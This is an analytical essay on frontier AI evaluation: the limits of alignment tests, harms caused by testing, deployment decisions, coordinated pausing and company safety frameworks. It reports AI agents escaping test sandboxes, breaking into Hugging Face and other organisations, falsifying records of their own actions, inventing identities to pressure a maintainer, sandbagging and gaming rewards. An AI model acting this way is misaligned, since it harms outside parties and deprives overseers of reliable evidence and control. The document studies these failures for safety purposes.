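Some researchers think that no improvement in testing will be enough for the most capable systems. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made this case in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) for long-term planning agents, which are AI systems that can plan and act over extended periods. They argued that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, since an agent that people can stop is less certain to achieve its goal.

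To test whether an agent would escape, a tester has to give it the opportunity. A real opportunity could let the agent escape during the test, while a capable agent may notice a fake one. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) sets out this dilemma in its summary of the article by Cohen and colleagues. They therefore thought that testing was unlikely to uncover the danger in sufficiently capable agents, and proposed that developers be barred from building such agents and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. Two of the five, Yoshua Bengio and Noam Kolt, had also worked on the Shevlane paper, so the criticism came partly from people who saw a use for evaluation.

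The argument is persuasive for an agent that plans well and reliably recognises tests. But a regulator would have to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable", which would require capability tests or a rough substitute such as the amount of computation used in training. The ban would remove the need for alignment tests on the most dangerous agents, but it would still depend on the capability evaluations in the 2023 scheme, which have problems with elicitation and sandbagging.

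Current models also still misbehave during tests. Mythos 5 continued to compromise safety research in more than one in eight of AISI's samples. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which use large amounts of computing power to search for faults, caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. There would be fewer such results if the models behaved well whenever they suspected a test. These results are somewhat reassuring about the models of 2026, but they do not answer Cohen and colleagues, because the agents they had in mind would not produce such evidence.

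### Combining weak evidence

A developer can combine several types of evidence. In the earlier example, the model had a 10% chance of being misaligned, and 95% of misaligned models passed the test. The developer could add an examination of the model's internals and a period of monitored use. If 60% of misaligned models and 95% of aligned ones pass the examination, and 50% of misaligned models and 95% of aligned ones pass the monitoring, then a model that passes all three checks has a 3.4% chance of being misaligned. That is about the same as after one pass on the much better test in the table above.

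The result assumes that the checks fail independently, but a model that conceals its intentions might pass more than one for the same reason. The evaluators can also share blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model they were judging, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions were more confident than its methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

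*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) answers the sceptics more modestly, by proposing to keep the tests but restrict the claims drawn from them. An evaluator would report the test conditions and state which claims about deployment the test still supports. For AISI's result, a restricted claim would be that Opus 5 rarely continued sabotage in those scenarios, under conditions that it could distinguish from real use when asked. This claim is accurate, but less useful to a company that wants to launch a product. The procedure does not guarantee that a model is safe.

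Anthropic has accepted part of this reasoning. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural evidence, and it intends to keep several parallel lines of argument. One relies on monitoring real use. Anthropic found attempts by Opus 5 to get around restrictions or reach services illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company, all apparently meant to finish the user's task. Monitoring has the advantage of covering real situations, but it can only find misbehaviour that the monitors recognise, and only after it has begun.

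Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would be the most valuable addition because it does not depend on the model revealing anything. So far it has produced useful leads, such as the remark about the grader, but no method that can certify a model's goals. It would be even more useful if models kept learning after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that test results would then become outdated as the model changed, and suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. There were no mature tools for this, and no frontier models yet learned continually.

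Alignment tests therefore do not yet meet the standard proposed in 2023. Shevlane and colleagues required "very strong assurance" of alignment for a model capable of extreme harm. The tests available in 2026 can rank models, find faults for developers to fix and sometimes show that a model is unsafe to release. They cannot provide that level of assurance about a model that distinguishes tests from real use 95% of the time. A developer with such a model has more reason to rely on limits to what the model can access than on its alignment score.

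## Harms that evaluation itself can cause

Models also need limits on what they can access during testing, because a test for dangerous abilities encourages a model to use them. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that the testing they proposed could spread dangerous capabilities, increase competition between developers, produce models that only look safer, and harm people while a test was running. Tests did harm people several times in 2026, on a far larger scale than anything in the early tests.

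### Spreading dangerous capabilities

People who test for a dangerous ability produce material that someone else could misuse. Shevlane and colleagues were concerned about four kinds:

- **Results** can show that a new offensive technology works and so attract investment in it. They give the nuclear bomb as an analogy: in the 1940s, the mere fact that one could be built was reportedly worth more than any technical secret about it.
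- **Datasets** of test tasks can serve as training material for a more dangerous model.
- **Elicitation techniques** that bring out a hidden ability in one model may work on similar models.
- **Specially trained models** may be dangerous in themselves. Where making one takes original research, they compare the work to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study it.

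The 2023 proposals advised caution about sharing evaluation results and techniques, especially techniques that took creativity or expert knowledge to develop. Work on the most dangerous models might need very high security and a demanding risk assessment. Caution about sharing conflicts with outsiders' need to know how a test was done before they rely on a negative result.

Anthropic has since trained a misbehaving model on purpose. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the experiment, which used 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. The resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, which were all simulated by another language model, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Simulating the targets is the sort of precaution that Shevlane and colleagues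 had in mind.

Anthropic also published the transcript of a real attack by one of its models for others to study, which helps researchers but might also help an attacker. In the clearest leak, which was unintended, OpenAI's agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). None of these accounts describes an attacker who benefited from evaluation material, so the hazard remains mostly potential, though such misuse would be hard to trace.

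### Competition between developers

A company that shares test results before a launch may reveal what its next product can do. Scores for dangerous capabilities also tend to rise with general ability, so a rival could learn that it is falling behind and cut its safety work to catch up.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers share more about alignment than about capability. A developer would promptly report unexpected or important alignment problems, normally with only a high-level description of how it trained the model. It would report dangerous capabilities only when a model crossed certain thresholds, which could be set high to avoid revealing much. It would withhold the details until deployment.

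On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests two days later. Anthropic's account of the review, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and that neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it had reached had noticed.

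This supports the proposed remedy of sharing alignment problems early, but it doesn't disprove the hazard, because a report of a failure reveals much less about a future product than a set of capability scores does. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether shared safety results have ever made a developer rush, since companies advertise their models' scores at launch anyway.

### Models that only look safer

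If a developer trains a model on a safety test, the model can learn the answers that the test rewards without behaving any better elsewhere. This can happen by accident when someone posts the test online and it ends up in the pre-training data. A developer could also do it deliberately to pass an audit. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests.

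The remedy proposed in 2023 was for developers and auditors to keep some "held out" evaluations private and ensure they don't overlap too much with the training tasks. A model can't memorise a test it has never seen, so a good score on one is better evidence that it behaves well in general.

Held-out tests don't remove a subtler problem, which arises from the scheme's own advice to avoid training models that fail. Discarding a failed model teaches it nothing, but it does change which models and training methods remain in use. Suppose that developers produce 100 models and discard all those that fail an alignment test:

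| Type of model | Before the test | Share that pass | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Visibly misaligned | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Misaligned but appears safe | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The test is useful here because it raises the share of aligned models from 30% to 65%. But it also raises the share that only appear safe from 10% to 22%, and it cannot detect most of the misaligned models that remain. Developers will then reuse the training methods that produced the remaining models. If methods that hide a fault are easier to find than methods that remove it, repeated rounds of testing will select for methods that hide faults.

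Shevlane and colleagues thought that selecting models by their evaluation results exerted weaker pressure than direct training. Training can adjust a model after every answer, whereas selection can only keep or reject the finished model. Still, they feared that over the long run the field would select for methods that produce deceptively aligned models. They therefore asked developers to correct the underlying cause of a bad result rather than make superficial changes that improve the score.

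Anthropic encountered a version of the direct problem in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments. It also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. These faults were in training rewards rather than safety tests, but they arose through the same mechanism.

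Superficial improvement has occurred, at least in training. There is less evidence for the slower selection effect, which would be very hard to observe because it favours models that pass the evaluations.

### From TaskRabbit to Hugging Face

In 2023, the standard example of harm during a test was the deceptive message that GPT-4 wrote to a TaskRabbit worker. Shevlane and colleagues thought that tests might distress such workers and that, in the extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model could spread itself might let it do so. They asked testers to set up safety protocols where necessary. Elsewhere, they recommended isolating risky models, monitoring them closely and tightly controlling their access to networks.

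In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

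OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, mostly examined events between 7 and 13 July, and had to let the company redact non-public information. They took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions they marked in the text.

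The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had already obtained the hidden code by cheating and believed the scorer would reject it for that reason. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The design of the test contributed to the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

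Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. If a model can alter the record of a test, it can also damage the evidence the test was meant to provide.

In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

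Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic had at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models said they believed the targets were simulated. By September it thought instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe.

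AISI had left internet access open so that it could measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI discovered the problem three days after the behaviour began, stopped the tests within about an hour, and found no resulting harm.

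In the TaskRabbit exercise, people had used the model to produce a deceptive message. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 deceived someone while trying to complete a technical task, though nobody had told it to.

METR (2026), by contrast, reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Poor containment and the limits of containment

Much of the harm came from neglecting precautions that Shevlane and colleagues had recommended three years earlier. Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software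 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One of OpenAI's teams had also seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant.

After pausing some of their work, all three organisations changed how they test:

- OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all evaluations that give tools to a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
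- Anthropic has software that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep them off the internet by default, state which targets are allowed and check that each task has a solution.
- AISI will require a reason for any internet access and monitor tests as they run.

These changes would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. OpenAI's case is harder to attribute to carelessness, because the company had tested the isolated environment and the agents escaped through several previously unknown flaws. Better isolation will help, but a developer cannot be sure of finding every flaw before a capable model does.

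Making tests safer can also make them less informative. To find the most a model can do, testers remove its safeguards, give it hard problems and encourage persistence. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Testing only under those conditions would be safer, but it would reveal less about what an attacker could do with a stolen model.

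Some precautions sacrifice much less information. Testers lose little by telling a model which systems are off limits. Checking that tasks have solutions is also sensible, but it is difficult for the most capable models, because a useful test needs problems that no existing model can solve. Nobody may know whether those problems have solutions.

Giving up evaluation would not have removed the danger. OpenAI's agents first used a message board and reached the internet without permission in May, during training. A developer that skipped capability tests would still train the same models, and its staff would still use them, but it would know less about what they could do. The incidents also exposed behaviour that earlier alignment tests had missed, although the organisations that were broken into had not agreed to be part of an experiment.

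These harms are a stronger reason to stop treating capability tests as harmless than to stop running them. Before running a cybersecurity test on one of the most capable models, testers need to assess the risks of the test itself and judge whether what they are likely to learn justifies the risk to outsiders. The 2023 proposals included most of the necessary precautions but presented them mainly as good practice. By 2026, a tester who could not take these precautions had a strong reason not to run the test.

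## From test results to decisions on training, deployment and security

Shevlane and colleagues set out the decisions that depend on model test results in order, from planning a training run to withdrawing a released model. Anderljung and colleagues added rules that match the conditions of a model's release to its assessed risk. Neither paper gives a score or a probability at which a developer has to act.

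### Before and during training

Shevlane and colleagues say the first line of defence is to avoid training models that are capable and misaligned enough to pose an extreme risk. This would not rule out models that are dangerous only because people might misuse them, so developers would have to manage that risk through release conditions and security.

The developer delays a training run if the training risk assessment is worrying enough, and pauses the run if a test during training is worrying enough. The developer then studies why the problem arose and changes the data, the network's design or the alignment techniques, or trains a smaller model instead.

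Pausing a training run leaves expensive computers idle and may break promises about launch dates. To make pausing easier, Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to have other useful projects ready to run on the computers, and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about when a model will be released.

### Before release

The developer next writes a deployment risk assessment, which covers whether the model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing before release, including time for outside researchers and auditors, but they don't say how long it should be. A minimum period would prevent a rushed launch from cutting testing short, though it wouldn't ensure that testers used the time well.

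If the results are bad, the developer can cancel the release or restrict it. It can limit the number of users, ban some applications, remove tools such as web browsing, stop customers from training the model further, or let the model answer questions but not carry out tasks. Shevlane and colleagues expect a safe release to be gradual, with the developer giving more people access as tests and small-scale use provide more evidence. They warn that even a very restricted release could be too risky if the model is capable enough and poorly aligned.

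Anderljung and colleagues propose four levels of risk, each with its own release rule, and illustrate them with examples from biology.

| Assessed risk | Example | Rule for release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions from frontier AI rules |
| No severe risk discovered, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Keep the model's files from high-risk parties and watch for techniques that make it more dangerous; possibly move it to the lowest level after about 12 months |
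| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity | Check customers' identities, restrict further training and permitted uses, and monitor closely |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | An assistant that can design pathogens capable of a COVID-level pandemic and order their manufacture by itself | Do not release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

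The lowest level requires severe harm to be "incredibly unlikely", even if people later make the model substantially more capable. A model's failure on a capability test is rarely enough to show this, so a frontier model that does badly on dangerous tasks would usually belong on the second level.

The 12-month watch period is a sensible way to avoid permanent restrictions based on a vague worry. But a year without clear evidence of danger is reassuring only if someone could have seen such evidence, and nobody can monitor copies that people run privately.

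The third and fourth levels differ partly in how well the safeguards work. The same model could therefore qualify for a restricted release at a company with reliable safeguards but not for any release at a company with poor ones.

### After release and inside the company

Testing continues after release because users find new ways to use a model and developers keep changing it. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to monitor use, design new tests based on what they find, and evaluate any update that could increase risk before launching it. A large update could go through the whole process again. They suggest measuring an update's size by the amount of additional training or the improvement in test scores. The amount of training would be a poor measure for an update that only gives the model new tools.

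Anderljung and colleagues suggest reassessing models before each large update as well as every three months. If a new technique for improving models appears at a random time, the next quarterly assessment will be six weeks away on average, so developers also need to follow new techniques between assessments.

If the risk turns out higher than expected, the developer tightens the safeguards or withdraws the model. The developer can do this only if it has kept control of the model's files. Anderljung and colleagues also advise against uses in which a sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous. A model is very hard to withdraw, for instance, if a hospital can't treat patients without it.

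Shevlane and colleagues add that a developer may need to test a highly capable model before its own staff use it, since a coding assistant could insert subtle flaws into the company's software. They gave this one short paragraph in 2023, but the point looks much more important since the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model involved was internal.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The pause resembles the minimum testing period proposed in 2023, but it would apply to internal use. If each model helped to build its successor, the pause would limit a company to between four and six generations a year, even if training took no time.

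### Disclosure and security

Shevlane and colleagues describe four ways for developers to tell others about their results:

- They can report worrying results to other developers, third parties or regulators. A regulator could use the reports to keep a list of high-risk or banned training methods.
- Before a release, they can share the risk assessment for comment, including their reasons for thinking the release is safe.
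- They can publish results in a form that helps other scientists to study the problem.
- They can show policymakers, the public or company leaders what a model does, through videos or interactive demonstrations.

Sharing the risk assessment is the most useful of these for preventing a mistaken release, because outsiders can object while the developer still has time to change its plans. Demonstrations are easier to understand, but they are also more likely to mislead, because one striking example doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Shevlane and colleagues suggest providing the evaluation results alongside demonstrations.

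The security measures have to work against outsiders such as criminals and hostile governments, against insiders such as employees and contractors, and against the model itself. Shevlane and colleagues recommend hiring people to attack the company's whole infrastructure in search of weaknesses. They also want staff to be able to disable a model's actions and connections quickly, and propose requiring two people's approval for any change to the systems that train or run the model. This would prevent a dishonest employee, or an engineer manipulated by the model, from making a change alone.

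A developer has to secure a model before the final test results are in, so it has to choose the level of protection from a forecast of those results. Mistakes are hard to reverse once copies of the model spread. Anderljung and colleagues recount that in February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the files of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

### One model through the workflow

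Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model called Heron. The company's previous model scored 20% on a private test of solving laboratory problems in virology, and the company treats a score of 50% as a serious warning. Experiments with small models suggest that Heron will score between 30% and 55%, so it could reach the warning level. The company starts training anyway, but strengthens its security and tests more often. A more cautious company would have chosen a smaller model.

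Halfway through training, Heron scores 48%. The company pauses, traces much of the increase to a collection of laboratory manuals in the training data, and restarts from an earlier checkpoint with the manuals removed from the data. The finished model scores 44%, but a copy that testers train on the manuals scores 58%. A customer allowed to train the model further could do the same.

The company now runs a trial with 80 novices, who attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous procedure. Of the 40 who use Heron, 12 succeed, compared with 8 of the 40 who don't. Heron's users are therefore 1.5 times as likely to succeed. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3, so the model may give no help or may more than triple a novice's chances.

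The safety team wants to put Heron on the third level. The product team prefers the second, because the trial has not "discovered" a severe risk. Anderljung and colleagues don't say how likely a risk has to be before it counts as discovered, so their definitions can't settle the dispute. A trial four times as large with the same success rates would narrow the interval to 1.0–2.2, but it would take months and still wouldn't show whether a 1.5-fold increase is acceptable.

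The company's leaders choose the third-level safeguards and release Heron to 500 verified customers. After 300,000 conversations, the monitors have found no misuse. If they would have noticed any misuse, it probably occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations among these customers. The company picked customers it trusted, so the result is weak evidence of what attackers would do, but the leaders still widen the release.

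Five months later, researchers publish free software that makes models much better at planning laboratory work. The next quarterly assessment is a month away, but the company tests Heron with the software immediately, and Heron's score rises to 70%. The company then lets only verified biologists ask virology questions and leaves the rest of the service running.

Another company could have trained a smaller model, chosen the second level or withdrawn Heron, and it too could have claimed to be following the proposals. The tests gave both companies better information, but their decisions also depended on how much risk their leaders would accept on other people's behalf.

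### Thresholds, authority and competitors

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that it was unclear which capabilities should count as "sufficiently dangerous". They considered letting an expert regulator keep a list and revise it over time, but worried that the list might keep growing and overburden developers. Legislators could instead require the regulator to weigh certain factors, such as the scale and probability of the harm a model would add. Anderljung and colleagues expected those estimates to be extremely difficult and contentious. Companies later set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks.

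The proposals also left unclear who should make the final decision. Shevlane and colleagues suggested an internal safety team that is independent of the people building the model and reports directly to the company's leaders. This would help bad news reach the leaders, but they would also be responsible for revenue. Approval by an outside body was only a possibility for the future, and Anderljung and colleagues did not specify which authority should be responsible in each country.

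Competition makes both problems worse. A company that pauses alone may lose customers while a rival releases an equally dangerous model. According to Anderljung and colleagues, other developers commonly reproduce or improve on a new result within one to two years, and sometimes sooner. DeepMind seems to have developed Gopher about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and Gopher outperformed GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. A pause by one company still keeps its own model from doing harm and gives others time to prepare, but it may not delay the danger for long.

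### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a response to this problem in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises their scheme in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
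3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capabilities and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme's main attraction is that a developer can stop without letting its rivals get ahead. But it requires a clear test result, and Heron's trial didn't produce one. The scheme also requires developers to agree on which models are "similar", and a company with a strong commercial reason to continue can usually point to some difference in its model's design.

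False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose that five developers each test four models a year, and that each test has an independent 2% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous capability. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and a single alarm could stop work at all five companies. This would give developers a reason to prefer tests that rarely find anything. Requiring a second team to confirm each failure would reduce false alarms, but it would delay the response to a real danger.

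Notifying competitors could also make them rush, and Shevlane and colleagues had warned that sharing test results could have the same effect. A binding commitment to pause would reduce that danger among the scheme's members, but a company outside it could use the pause to catch up.

The legal objection to a pause is that competitors would be agreeing to produce less. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Under the *per se* rule, courts ordinarily condemn agreements to restrict output, and they do so without weighing the benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", where they weigh the benefits for competition against the harm. A pause that made the public safer wouldn't necessarily benefit competition, so even this more lenient test might not help much.

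Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The legal assessments in the table are Felstead's.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers make no commitment but face public pressure to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to use outside testers, notify one another of failures and pause | Considerable, because courts could treat it as an agreement to restrict output |
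| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when any participant's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the case for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation requires developers to pause | None for developers who pause to comply |

The voluntary version is the safest one that companies could start without new legislation, but it is the easiest to abandon. The mutual auditor looks like the best compromise in theory. It still has a legal weakness, because a failure by one company's model would stop work at another.

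These objections became less hypothetical in September 2026. Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of rival companies endorsed it the same day. Within a week, subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs don't object to each company deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They therefore accept something close to the first and last versions in the table.

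Public endorsements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. In November a federal judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't establish that the companies broke the law.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former US antitrust officials have mostly doubted that AI companies need a special exemption to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. The government's 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats is a possible model, but it covers technical warnings and doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The warning in step 3 would therefore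 probably be easier for a company to defend than the pause that follows it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also finds only partial protection in existing exemptions and describes legislation as important.

Ya Libnan reports that by the end of November, Amodei was arguing that only a law could ensure that every company complied. A legal requirement would remove the antitrust problem and bind companies that refused to join a voluntary scheme, but it would apply only where a government could enforce it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying rules to the models that people in a country can use, so that developers couldn't avoid the rules by moving abroad. These rules could keep a foreign company's dangerous model off the domestic market, but they couldn't stop the company from training it.

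## How developers turned the proposals into safety frameworks

By the time Amodei called for a law, AI companies had spent three years writing rules for themselves. Their published safety frameworks set capability thresholds in advance and require specific safeguards to be in place if a model reaches them. The frameworks partly supplied the thresholds that the 2023 papers had left open.

People who disagree about when a model will be able to help build a biological weapon can still agree on what a company should do if one can. The company also promises to do this before it has a finished model to sell, when it has less to lose by being cautious. But it still has to judge whether a given model meets the condition, and it can rewrite the promise.

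### The first three frameworks

ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 before its release, developed the idea into the "responsible scaling policy". Such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until those protections improve. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), adopting such a policy should ideally be a reliable signal that a developer will notice when further scaling is too dangerous and react appropriately. ARC Evals also wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a developer was keeping its commitments, and to prevent rushed or opaque changes to them.

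Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its explanation of such policies. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level required particular safeguards. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

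OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a test version of its Preparedness Framework. It graded models from low to critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model whose risk remained above medium with safeguards in place. In May 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's version. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with such policies.

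The documented links between the safety frameworks and the 2023 papers are mostly through people. Allan Dafoe, who co-signed Google DeepMind's announcement, also co-wrote the Shevlane paper, as did Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the approach that inspired its own scaling policy, and METR also dates the idea of such policies to its work in 2023.

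Other similarities are weaker evidence of borrowing. Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Shevlane and colleagues had given the same figure for damage but put deaths in the tens of thousands. The condition that the harm would not otherwise have happened resembles the counterfactual standard in Anderljung and colleagues' paper. Anthropic may have borrowed from both papers, but people who worked so closely together could also have arrived at similar definitions independently.

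### The frameworks in 2026

All three companies have revised their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, according to its changelog. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 in April 2025, and OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026. The table also includes the review process that OpenAI described in November.

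| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities covered | Chemical and biological weapons; acceleration of AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research |
| Thresholds | For AI research: AI doubles the pace at which overall AI capabilities improve | High: the model amplifies existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it opens unprecedented new ones | Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards |
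| When tests are run | For new models and for regular risk reports | Before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release | Throughout a model's life |
| Required response | Publish risk reports and safety goals; no unilateral duty to pause | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: adequate safeguards during development too | Prepare safeguards in advance and apply them when a model reaches a level |
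| Who decides | The company; its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review | The company; an internal advisory group may review decisions and a board committee oversees them | The company, which involves outsiders where it thinks this appropriate |
| Place of propensity | A main subject of the risk reports | Not a tracked category, but each stage now requires evidence of alignment | Assessed together with AI research; includes monitoring for deceptive alignment |

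The thresholds are mostly defined in words rather than numbers, so two reasonable people could look at the same test scores and disagree about whether a model "amplifies" an existing route to severe harm. The frameworks specified what developers should do after a model crossed a threshold, but left much of the disagreement about where the threshold was unresolved.

The frameworks also cover fewer dangerous capabilities than the nine in the Shevlane paper. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in 2025 and said it would address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation that September. OpenAI has since included manipulation and loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to show how it meets new legal requirements.

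Propensity is hard to fit into an if-then rule, because the "if" is usually something a model is able to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the first version had covered in one sentence. But it found the planned safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also objected that OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that safeguards worked, so the framework committed the company to little. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* made a similar complaint about that company's latest version. It praised a stricter security standard and a new kind of capability level, but called the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

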